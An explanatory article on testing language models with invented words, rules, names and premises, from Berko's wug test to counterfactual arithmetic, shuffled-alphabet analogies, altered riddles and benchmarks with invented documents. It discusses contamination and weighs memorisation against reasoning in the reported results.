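# Testing language models with invented words, rules, names and premises

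## What are invented stimuli, and what are they meant to separate?

An invented stimulus is material made up for a test, such as a word, a rule, a name or a question about something that does not exist. Because the material is new, the test taker cannot answer by remembering it. Psychologists used the method on children long before computer scientists used it on language models.

The classic example is Jean Berko's 1958 study, *The Child's Learning of English Morphology*, which tested whether children learn rules for English word endings or only a stock of words. Berko showed children between four and seven a picture of a bird-like animal and said "This is a wug." She then showed them a picture of two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two ...". Of the children in the study, 91% said "wugs". A child may have memorised a real plural such as "witches", but a child who says "wugs"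 must be applying some rule, having never heard that plural before. A made-up word with no established meaning, such as "wug", is called a nonce word.

Children did much worse on other nonce words. For "tass", "gutch", "kazh" and "niz", which need the longer ending of "glasses", between 28% and 36% of the children gave the right plural, and most of the rest left the word unchanged. Berko also warned against reading too much into "wugs". English does not allow an "s" sound directly after a "g", so a child who adds something like an "s" will produce the correct "z" sound without having to choose it. Words such as "kra", "tor" and "lun" are a stricter test because either sound could follow, and 79% to 86% of the children chose correctly. So a new word rules out memory of that word, but the child may still be using a simpler rule than the one the tester has in mind.

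### Why the question came back

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues, and it generates text by making that prediction repeatedly. Its input and output are made up of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

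Berko could be confident that no child had heard of a gutch. It is harder to be confident that a language model has never seen an invented word, partly because models are trained on so much text and partly because outsiders seldom know what that text was. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades AI developers each year on what they disclose, reported an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Some of that fall may come from new questions and newly added companies. But according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies tended to score poorly on training data in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

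The wug is now a poor test for a model. *What Toddlers Know They Don't Know About Plurals*, an article in The American Scholar about the experiment, prints Berko's question together with the answer. A model with that page in its training data could produce "wugs" without applying any rule. This problem, in which the training data contains test items or close copies of them, is usually called contamination. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) also describes a milder form, in which the training data contains many exercises of the same type but not the test items themselves. In its example from school mathematics, a model that has seen three problems of a certain kind may have to work out the fourth, whereas one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something more like muscle memory.

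Repeating Berko's experiment on models therefore requires new words. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared models with people on 30 invented words per language, made by changing the first consonant of real ones. The size of a language's community predicted the models' accuracy better than the complexity of its grammar did. This suggests that the amount of text available in a language still matters when the words are new.

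### Four ways to reach the same answer

Suppose a puzzle gives a few Welsh sentences with English translations and asks for the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales". The answer is *Aeth meddyg i Gymru*. Puzzles like this come from linguistics olympiads, contests for school students that began in Moscow in 1965. Solvers don't need to know Welsh, because they can work out the word order and word forms from the example sentences. A language model could arrive at this answer in at least four ways.

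A language model may have memorised a test item, meaning that it reproduces the specific item or answer from its training data. UKLO's *Past problems*, the online archive of the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, lists Welsh puzzles from 2012 and 2019 with their solutions, so a model could have been trained on both.

A model may draw on parametric knowledge, the facts and patterns stored in its weights, rather than on information in the prompt (the text that the user supplies). If it has learned enough Welsh, it can translate the sentence and ignore the clues. In *LingOly-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed from puzzles the information that a solver needs, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, still produced this sentence. They attribute this to direct translation, though recalling a published solution would produce the same answer.

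A model may match a surface pattern. If one clue is *Aeth athro i Gymru*, "A teacher went to Wales", and another contains *meddyg* for "doctor", the model can translate "A doctor went to Wales" by swapping one word for the other.

A model may instead apply a general procedure. The clues show that the verb comes first, that Welsh has no word for "a", and that *Cymru*, the name for Wales, changes its first letter after *i* ("to"). A solver with those rules can build the sentence from its parts and can also translate new phrases. For "to Cardiff", it would change *Caerdydd* and write *i Gaerdydd*, while a solver that only swaps words would write *i Caerdydd*.

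On the original question, all four routes lead to the same sentence, so a correct answer is weak evidence of which route the model took. A newly written Welsh sentence rules out memorisation of the item, but the model could still use its knowledge of Welsh. A made-up or heavily disguised language makes most of that knowledge unusable too. Novelty is less effective against surface matching, so the tester has to write questions, like the one about Cardiff, for which copying the nearest example gives the wrong answer.

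Correct answers from newer models are no easier to explain. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, took 53 olympiad puzzles and deleted from each the clue on which the most questions depended. In a puzzle about Pali, for example, only one clue contains the word *hoti* ("is"), which two of the questions need. Judged word by word, 46 of the 53 puzzles lost something that at least one question required. Majmudar and Filatova told three frontier models (among the most capable available) to abstain, or decline to answer, whenever the clues were insufficient. The models rarely abstained and often answered correctly. Majmudar and Filatova leave open whether the models remembered the puzzles, knew the languages or worked out the answers from the remaining clues, where related forms can sometimes reveal a missing word form.

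Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A reasoning model is one whose developer trained it to write a long chain of thought first. Nwadike and colleagues explain that the steps help because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it can do more computation on harder problems by writing more tokens. But a model can also write out a half-remembered solution step by step, so the existence of a chain of thought does not show where the answer came from.

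### What testers invent

The designs differ in what the tester makes up.

- A rule. The tester keeps a familiar task and changes one of its conventions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, had models add numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, as one of eleven such tasks. The altered task is a counterfactual variant, and the ordinary one is the default version.
- A name. Invented people, companies, places and dates replace the real ones in a document, and the questions keep their structure. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, did this with the opening sections of Wikipedia articles.
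- A language. This can be as small as one nonce word or as large as a grammar and vocabulary that nobody speaks.
- The surface of a problem. Obfuscation replaces the symbols of a problem and keeps the steps of its solution. Khouja and colleagues respelled olympiad puzzles so that a real language no longer looks like itself.
- The thing asked about. The question contains a fabricated premise, a false assumption such as the existence of a drug that nobody has ever made. A good answer abstains or points out that there is no such drug. The characteristic failure is confabulation, a fluent and specific answer with no basis in fact or in the prompt.
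- A fact placed in training. Researchers write documents around an invented fact, train a model on them, and then look for the places where the fact affects its answers. Here the tester gives up on keeping the material out of the training data, and in exchange knows exactly what went in.

Some of these stimuli are invented only to a degree. Base 9 is an old idea. Wu and colleagues needed only conditions that differ from those assumed in most text, so they did not try to guarantee that their variants were absent from the training data. A word the tester has just coined is new in a much stricter sense.

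### Why a test needs the familiar version too

Suppose a model gets 40% of its base-9 sums right. It may have learned to add only in base 10, or it may be bad at addition in general. Its score on equally hard base-10 sums helps distinguish the two. If it gets 42% of those right, the trouble is with addition, whereas 98% would mean the trouble is with base 9. The familiarity gap measures this difference by subtracting the score on the matched invented version from the score on the default version. It is 2 points in the first case and 58 in the second.

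Berko's study already contained pairs of this kind. Asked for plurals, 91% of the children managed "glasses" but only 36% managed "tasses", from the invented word "tass". Berko could conclude that children of this age have the "-es" ending in words they know but do not yet extend it to new ones. The result for "tass" alone might have suggested that they could not produce the ending at all. The past tense results were similar, with 73% right on "melted" and 33% on the invented "motted".

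The real and invented items in a pair have to match in everything except familiarity. Only 17% of the children Berko tested knew "rang" as the past tense of "ring", while 78% gave an acceptable past tense for the invented verb "bing". The results differ because "ring" is irregular, whereas Berko accepted the regular "binged". Treating the two verbs as a matched pair would lead to the mistaken conclusion that children handle invented verbs better than real ones.

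Tighidet and colleagues raise the same objection to CofCa, an earlier benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on which models scored lower with invented documents than with real ones. CofCa used different questions for the real and invented documents, so a difference in difficulty between the questions could account for the entire gap. Their own benchmark has 12 questions on each of 100 documents and ten invented versions of every document. The replacements must keep each problem intact, so events stay in their original order, and if a text gives the numbers of dead and injured and a total, the invented numbers still add up.

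Even with a well-matched pair, a model may fail because it missed the instruction that changed the rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a simple side question about the new rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. If a model answers that 9 comes after 8, it is still counting in base 10, and its wrong sums are poor evidence about whether it can add in another base.

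### Reasoning and recall together

In these tests, reasoning means applying rules to new cases. Khouja and colleagues use nearly the same definition. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly, as a search through intermediate steps in which which step to take next and when to stop depend on the earlier steps. The looser definition seems to fit these tests better, because scores on new cases give direct evidence about whether a model can apply rules but little evidence about its internal process.

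Success on an invented item can still depend on memory. The child who says "wugs" learned the plural ending from real words, and a model that adds correctly in base 9 presumably relies on what it learned about carrying digits in base 10. The tests are meant to show how far a skill extends beyond the material it was learned from.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) shows the two mixing even in a very small decision, the choice between "a" and "an". That choice depends on sound, not spelling ("an hour", "a university"), and a language model receives only text. A model represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. In three small open models, Kim and Lee found a single direction in that space that separates tokens beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning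 with a consonant sound. They fitted this direction on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and it then classified nearly all the exceptions correctly, with at most two errors per model.

Kim and Lee next ran a version of the wug test. They generated 500 artificial embeddings that resemble those of real words, varying only their position along the sound direction. They put each artificial token into a Chinese sentence, which has nothing corresponding to the choice between "a" and "an", and had the models translate it into English. As the token moved from the consonant end to the vowel end, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an". None of these tokens appeared in the training data, so memorised pairings cannot explain the shift. Kim and Lee call this "rule-like generalization", using the phrase to describe the models' behaviour without claiming that the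 models contain a symbolic rule. The preference for "a" at the consonant end was also stronger than the preference for "an" at the vowel end. This is consistent with "a" being much more common in English, so the generalisation still reflects word frequencies in the training text.

Tighidet and colleagues found a similar mixture in longer tasks. All nine models they tested did worse at reasoning questions when invented names and numbers replaced the real ones and changed the answer. But the models' wrong answers about the invented documents were rarely the correct answers about the real ones, as they often should have been if the models were repeating stored facts instead of reasoning. Familiar material evidently helped the models, but mostly in some less direct way than letting them recall the answer.

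## What happens when the rules of a familiar task are changed?

In 2023, Wu and colleagues set the pattern for tests that change one rule of a familiar task. They treat a task as a function, f_w, that turns an input x into an output under a "world" w, the set of conventions assumed in the task. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. For programming, w includes the rule for numbering the items in a list. The default world consists of the conventions used in most examples in ordinary text, such as base 10.

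An ordinary test keeps the world w fixed and varies the input x. Wu and colleagues keep the task the same and change w. Their prompt states the task and the input and describes the world, and they treat the model's answer as its attempt at f_w(x), the correct output for x in that world. If the default and changed worlds are equally hard, better performance in the default one suggests that the model's procedure is tied to it.

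### A sum in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and addition works as in school except that a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The right-hand column, 7 + 2, comes to nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1. The left-hand column, 2 + 6 plus the carried 1, also comes to nine, so the answer is 100. Converted to base 10, the sum is 25 + 56 = 81, or nine nines.

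A model that answers 89 has added correctly in the wrong base. It may have missed the instruction, or it may have understood the instruction but failed to apply it. The comprehension check is meant to separate these cases. It uses a second function, g_w, which is much easier than f_w but also depends on the world. For arithmetic, g_w gives the next number. The number after 28 is 29 in base 10 and 30 in base 9. Wu and colleagues asked 200 such questions in each base. Half used numbers ending in the highest digit, where finding the next number requires a carry, and half used numbers ending in 0, where it does not. This kept a model from passing by always carrying.

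The check is fairly rough. Wu and colleagues chose each check task, g_w, by intuition, and some of these tasks contain a piece of the main task. In the programming test, for example, the model must work out the result of a short line of code, so it could fail because it is weak at programming. The arithmetic check is also lenient. A model that always counted in base 10 would still get about half of the base-9 questions right, because some answers are the same in both bases, such as 21 following 20.

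### The results from 2023

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, an early version of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's PaLM-2, all long since superseded. These are GPT-4's scores on five of the eleven tasks, in percent, when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Changed rule | Default | Counterfactual | Familiarity gap (points) | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
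| Two-digit addition | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 59.6 | 90.0 |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 48.7 | 90.9 |
| The card game SET | A different rule for one attribute | 100.0 | 61.0 | 39.0 | 96.0 |
| Legality of chess openings | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8 | 53.6 | 34.2 | 100.0 |
| Logical deduction | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 16.1 | 97.4 |

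The chess result is worse than it looks, because half of the openings were legal and GPT-4 did barely better on the altered board than the 50% that guessing would give. The deduction test may also understate the gap between ordinary and altered premises. Wu and colleagues made the premises absurd by replacing words, and they point out that a model could put the original words back and solve the ordinary problem.

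GPT-4 scored high on the checks, so a misunderstanding of the new rules probably doesn't explain its errors. The other models' results are harder to interpret. Without step-by-step prompting, Claude got 99.8% of the base-10 sums right and 0.2% of the base-9 sums. But it scored only 47.5% on the base-9 check, about what it would have scored by ignoring the instruction and counting in base 10.

The sampling slightly favours the default version, base 10. For the other bases, Wu and colleagues kept only sums whose answers differ from the base-10 answers, so every base-9 sum involves a carry, whereas many base-10 sums do not. I doubt this explains much, because GPT-4 got all 1,000 of the base-10 sums right when it answered directly, including the ones with carries.

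### Common rules and rare ones

Performance dropped less when the new rule was more common. When the models answered directly, all four did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. GPT-4 scored 82.3% in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, against 23.4% in base 9 and 38.4% in base 11. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10, but programmers write about bases 8 and 16 far more often. Similarly, with guitar chords, GPT-4 did best with "drop D", the altered tuning that guitarists use most. "Default" and "counterfactual" conditions therefore lie on a single scale from very common to very rare.

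Worked examples closed most of the gap in addition. With 16 solved sums in the prompt, GPT-4's score in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, compared with 99.9% in base 10. In base 8, a single example raised the score from 60.2% to 97.3%. In bases 11 and 16, a single example lowered the score, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits. Wu and colleagues stress that the gains were levelling off and that a gap remained. But 16 examples can hardly teach addition from nothing, so GPT-4 presumably had most of the procedure already and often failed to apply it when given only a description of the rule.

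Wu and colleagues also tried longer sums. When the numbers went from two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. They see an effect of memorisation here, because a memorised answer should not get harder to produce as the sum gets longer. I think this is their weakest argument.

A constant chance of error in each column would have much the same effect. A model that gets 38.6% of two-digit sums right would then get about 15% of four-digit sums right, since 0.386 squared is 0.149. Scores in bases 11 and 16, however, fell faster than this.

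Models that scored higher on the default version of a task generally scored higher on the counterfactual version too, and chords that GPT-4 found easier in the standard tuning were also easier for it in the altered tunings. Wu and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests still have some value, and that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. Their spatial task was an exception, because GPT-4 did better than PaLM-2 under the usual compass directions but much worse when the directions were rotated by 180 degrees. GPT-4's accuracy at placing objects in a room fell from 98% to 9%, although it passed every comprehension check, while PaLM-2's rose from 84% to 91%.

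### How far newer models have closed the gap

Results from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the gap has disappeared for short sums in larger models but persists for long calculations in small ones. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) gave four OpenAI models problems in a range of number bases. One version of the test replaced the letter symbols with random tokens. GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, solved every problem in both versions. The test records only a pass or a fail for each base, so it is much coarser than the 2023 test, which used 1,000 sums per base. Still, a model that failed most base-9 sums, as GPT-4 did, would be unlikely to solve every problem.

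In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used harder arithmetic and smaller models. They gave eight open reasoning models, with 1.5 billion to 120 billion weights, addition and multiplication problems in bases 7 and 10, using numbers of one to ten digits. Each model had 32 attempts at every problem. In base-10 addition, every model solved every problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the models failed all 32 attempts on an average of 40% of the problems. These two results differ in operation as well as base, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of familiarity alone. They do show that stating the carrying rule in plain words in the prompt is not enough for models of this size once the calculation gets long.

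The smallest model got only 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on its first attempt, but it solved 98% of them within 32 attempts. Guessing would rarely hit the right three-digit number, so the model could evidently carry out the procedure, but not reliably. The same model never succeeded on base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. Some of the multiplication failures probably occurred because Liu and colleagues cut every attempt off at 10,240 tokens. Base-7 multiplication used 7,391 tokens on average, so many attempts may have ended before the model reached an answer.

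Training a small model to reason does not necessarily remove the gap either. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. On questions whose premises contradict known facts, accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a model with 7 billion weights and from 64.2% to 36.0% for one with 3 billion. The paper attributes the drop to recitation of memorised knowledge, citing the models' chains of thought. Counting how many wrong answers match the real-world fact would test this better. Tighidet and colleagues looked for such matches in their invented documents and found few.

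Base-9 addition has since become a common test. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes sums in bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16, the same five that Wu and colleagues used. A perfect score in base 9 is therefore weaker evidence that a model has learned a general procedure for addition than it would have been in 2023, because a newer model may have trained on many more such sums.

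### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

A similar change of rule led to a dispute about whether language models can reason by analogy. The dispute concerned letter-string problems, which Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell introduced to evaluate computer models of analogy. For example, the solver is told that "a b c d" becomes "a b c e" and has to work out what "i j k l" becomes. The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

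For *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu wrote a new set of these problems and gave them to 57 undergraduates and to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. GPT-3 did better overall. The researchers took this and other results as evidence that a capacity for analogy had emerged in the model without training on the particular tasks.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be relying on memorization, because the problems were new but used the familiar order of the alphabet. They shuffled the alphabet, printed the new order in the prompt and asked the same kinds of question. In some problems the letters also moved two steps instead of one. A model that understands what "next letter" means should be able to work with any order, but GPT-3 did worse on these problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell reported a similar drop in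 early 2024. Their fuller study later that year, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), varied the number of displaced letters from 2 to 20 and added an alphabet of symbols. It also used a comprehension check from Wu and colleagues, asking the models to name the letter that follows a given one.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu published their reply between those two studies, in 2024, as *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They point out that their original tests included number puzzles they had designed from scratch, called the Digit Matrices, on which GPT-3 also beat the human participants. Their main argument is that the shuffled-alphabet problems require counting, which language models are known to do badly, so the models might fail even if they can reason by analogy.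 One of the shuffled alphabets begins "x y l k w b f z t n j". If "x y l k" becomes "x y l b", the last letter has moved two steps, from k past w to b, so "b f z t" should become "b f z j". To see this, a solver has to work out the positions of letters in an unfamiliar list.

To test this, Webb and colleagues gave the problems to about 200 people and to two versions of GPT-4, one of which could write and run computer code. People clearly outperformed the version without code. The version with code used it to look up the positions of letters and did about as well as people. Its correct answers usually came with an accurate explanation of the rule, and 46% of its errors followed some other valid rule, compared with 39% of the human errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

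The reply answers the claim that models solve analogies only when the problems resemble their training data. It is hard to see how GPT-4 could have matched people on a shuffled alphabet just by repeating its training data, even though some of the problems came from Hodel and West's public repository. The reply is less convincing about counting, because the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than access to code. The prompt for the version without code told it to give only the answer, while the version with code could reason at length first. The improvement may therefore come partly or wholly from the chain of thought. A fairer comparison would let GPT-4 write out its steps without running code.

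Counting is also a poor explanation for failures on the one-step problems, which only require finding a letter in the printed list and reading off its neighbour. Lewis and Mitchell's check tests this skill alone, so a model that passes it and still fails the one-step analogies must have some other difficulty. The reply also does little to defend the original claim about GPT-3, since the new experiment used GPT-4. The critics seem right that the skill was fragile in the models of the time, but Webb and colleagues also seem right that this fragility doesn't mean the models were reciting.

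### Riddles with the trick removed

In all the tests so far, the new rule is stated in the prompt. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed familiar problems without telling the models. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and altered a few words in each so that the trick no longer applied, calling the results "riddle riddles". In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on a Friday, stays for three days and leaves on Friday. The solution is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, and the solution is that Monday comes three days after Friday.

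They gave nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, asking for one answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model graded the responses, and its grades agreed closely with those of a person who checked 240 of them. 100 adults also answered six of the questions each, on paper and with no time limit. Any logically valid answer counted as correct, even if it was not the expected one.

| | Genuine riddles (%) | Altered riddles (%) |
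|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

All nine models did worse on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones, whereas people did much better on the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models gave an inventive, riddle-style solution to a question that needed only a literal reading. The human scores on genuine riddles are not directly comparable with the models' scores, because Fascendini and colleagues discarded answers from people who already knew a riddle but could not do the same for the models.

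They did measure how well the models knew the riddles, by giving each model the first 40% of the words of each genuine riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, while one model reproduced only 3%. Across the nine models, the share of riddles reproduced had a rank correlation of .88 with accuracy on genuine riddles, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation is strong, but it covers only nine models, and a more capable model may both remember more text and solve more riddles.

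In a comparison of individual riddles, the more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General ability would not explain both results. Good recall does not always lead to failure on altered riddles, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tied for the best recall and still got 86% of the altered riddles right.

Some of the altered questions are odd. For one about when Christmas ends, only December 25 is marked correct, although January 5 is a defensible answer. Many describe an ordinary event and then ask how it is possible, which encourages the reader to look for a trick. People saw the same wording and mostly gave the plain answer, so the wording cannot explain the whole difference.

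A more serious objection is that a question that looks like a famous riddle usually is one, so a model might reasonably take the altered version for a misquotation. Fascendini and colleagues reply that, even if this guess is rational, the models are still responding to the question's appearance instead of its content. That fairly describes what the models did, but it leaves open what they could do, because the study didn't check whether they understood the question. Such a check could ask which day the cowboy left. A model that answered Monday but still explained that Friday was his horse would have registered the change and failed to use it, while one that answered Friday would have misread the question.

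None of the nine models ran in a thinking or extended-reasoning mode, and the prompt left little room for working through the problem, so the scores reflect quick answers from early-2026 models. A model that reasons at length before answering has more opportunity to notice details such as the cowboy leaving on Monday.

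## What happens when real names and facts are replaced by invented ones?

A tester can also keep a task's rules and replace the people, places and numbers in it. The steps to the answer stay the same, but the model can no longer get the answer by remembering the original. The method is easiest to see in school mathematics, where problems are short and have few details to change.

### Templates for school mathematics

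GSM8K is a popular set of more than 8,000 grade-school word problems, so some of its test questions may well have ended up in training data. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of those test questions into templates. Suppose Maria shares 12 apples equally among 3 friends. A template keeps the sentence but treats "Maria", 12 and 3 as variables, each with a set of permitted values. It also requires the number of friends to divide the number of apples, so that the answer is a whole number. A program then chooses the values at random within these limits. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each question, giving 50 parallel tests of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

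Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. The drop was negligible for some models, including GPT-4o. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing only the names, which had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also hypothesised that language models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

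They thought it revealing that a model's score varied so much between the 50 parallel tests. The best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart for one small model, Gemma2-9B, and about 15 points apart for another, Phi-3.5-mini. But chance alone could produce differences this large. A model with an 80% chance of solving each question has a standard deviation of 4 points on a 100-question test, since √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Over 50 such tests, its best and worst scores would typically differ by about 18 points. An early critique, *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, used the paper as its case study of gaps in statistical analysis.

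Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models, all with openly available weights, and tested whether the drop itself was real. Fifty versions of one problem are not fifty independent pieces of evidence, because a model that finds the original hard will probably find most of the versions hard too. They therefore fitted this equation for each model:

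log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u_t

In this equation, p is the chance of a correct answer, V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and u_t accounts for the difficulty of template t. A negative b means that a correct answer is less likely on the new versions. The researchers estimated b 2,000 times, each time on a new random sample of templates, to see how much it depended on the choice of problems. The estimate differed significantly from zero for 8 of the 20 models.

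Długosz and colleagues also found that the new versions contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges close. To account for this, they added to the equation the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the question. A question containing 12 and 300 scores 1.08 + 2.48 = 3.56. With this term included, the drop was no longer significant in half of the remaining cases, so harder arithmetic probably explains some of what had looked like an effect of unfamiliarity. The reanalysis undermines the general claim about language models, but it does not show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because with 100 original questions it could detect only fairly large differences.

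In *GSM-Symbolic*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% when questions included an added remark that should not affect the answer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a rerun from March 2026, tested GPT-4o again along with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released these questions, so the rerun used 945 new ones with remarks written by Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy dropped about as much as in the original study. But many of the remarks could reasonably change the answer, such as one about a review that had downgraded three of a basketball player's shots to two-pointers. GPT-5.5 classified only 117 of the 945 remarks as truly irrelevant, and on those questions accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

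A language model did this sorting, so it may have thrown out the remarks that mislead language models. However, a more lenient model kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. The rerun treats the benchmark as saturated, meaning that current models all score too high on it to be told apart.

### How to make a matched document

Replacing the names, dates and totals in an encyclopedia article takes more care because they depend on one another. Tighidet and colleagues adapted the template method to such articles for MemoReason, their benchmark from September 2026. They started with the openings of Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme and Toyota, and proceeded roughly as follows.

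1. Mark the entities. Annotators tag each name, number and date that can change, using 14 types such as person, place and award. They link tags that have to change together, such as a country's name and the word for its people.
2. Write the constraints. Besides keeping totals consistent and events in order, these preserve a stated gap between two years, or keep a number above one where the text uses a plural. The software draws each new number from a range around the old one, so that nobody lives to 800.
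3. Write each answer as a formula over the tags, such as the year of one event minus the year of another. The software can then work out the correct answer for every new version.
4. Sample the replacements. Claude Opus 4.6 proposes pronounceable invented names, and a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying a list of conditions, chooses the numbers and dates.
5. Check that the invented names do not exist, by searching Wikipedia and the web. People then review the names, and a program confirms that every constraint holds.

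One of the resulting documents describes the liberation of a country called Velanthor in 1938 and the formation of its Sovereign Pact Stability Council in 1949. One question is how many years passed between the two events, and the answer is 11.

Changing the names does not always hide the original. An article about "the greatest sprinter" still points to a real person, so the annotators made such descriptions vaguer. Claude drafted the tags, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them, which took about 200 hours. They had to correct nearly half of the question-and-answer pairs. A later audit found subtle faults in 15 questions, and the team corrected them before release.

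CofCa, a 2024 benchmark, shows why this work is worthwhile. It asked different questions about its real and invented documents, so a difference in question difficulty could explain the whole gap between the two sets of scores. As Tighidet and colleagues point out, the design also leaves no matching real answer to compare with a model's mistake on an invented item, so nobody can tell whether the model was repeating a remembered fact. CofCa's conclusion may still be right, and the results of Tighidet and colleagues support it, but CofCa's scores cannot establish it.

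### Where accuracy falls

The 12 questions on each MemoReason document cover four types of question and three types of answer. Some answers change with the invented details, some stay the same, and some questions have no answer in the document, so the model should say so. In all there are 1,200 tasks about real documents and 12,000 about invented ones. Where the answer changes, accuracy fell by these amounts, in percentage points:

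| Question type | Range over nine models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.4 to 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Dates and durations | 2.6 to 15.6 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Other inference | 7.4 to 15.7 | 9.6 | 11.8 |
| Finding a stated fact | 1.9 to 9.3 | 3.1 | 7.8 |

Every model lost between 6.5 and 8.1 points on average across the three kinds of reasoning question, and all nine drops were statistically significant. Tighidet and colleagues suggest that arithmetic scores fell least because models train on many similar exercises, whereas inference questions follow fewer standard patterns.

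The last row of the table shows that all nine models also did worse with invented details when they only had to find a stated fact. That takes almost no reasoning, so the gap may not measure reasoning alone. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, lost 7.8 points on finding facts and 8.0 on reasoning questions overall, so its whole gap could come from trouble reading or copying unfamiliar details. This explanation fits Claude Sonnet 4.6 less well, because it lost more than twice as much on reasoning as on finding facts.

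The models' accuracy mostly fell less when the correct answer stayed the same in the invented document. Changes in reasoning accuracy ranged from a 6.0-point loss to a 1.5-point gain, and only three models had significant losses. The replacements had no consistent effect on questions with no answer in the document.

Models differ in which replacements lower their scores. Tighidet and colleagues tested three models on questions whose answers stayed the same, replacing either only the names or only the numbers and dates. New names significantly lowered one model's score, by 3.8 points, and new numbers and dates lowered another's by 4.5. The third showed no significant loss from either change.

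### How large is a gap of three points?

Over all 12 kinds of question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.67% on real documents and 92.30% on invented ones. The familiarity gap is 95.67 − 92.30 = 3.37 points, which sounds small. But its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, and 7.70 / 4.33 = 1.78. Someone relying on the model would therefore see 78% more mistakes with unfamiliar material. Tighidet and colleagues call this figure the error ratio and report it beside the gap:

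| Model | Real (%) | Invented (%) | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | 3.37 | 1.78 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | 3.38 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | 1.34 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | 1.37 | 1.06 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | 5.31 | 1.28 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, is wrong three times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 on invented documents, yet it seems more robust if judged only by the gap between scores on real and invented documents. A weak model can have a small gap because it already fails many of the questions about real documents, so it has fewer points to lose.

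Averaging over different kinds of question also hides some of the effect. Llama-3.1-8B lost 6.6 points on reasoning questions whose answers changed, about as much as the stronger models. Its overall gap is small because it did slightly better with invented details on some of the other questions.

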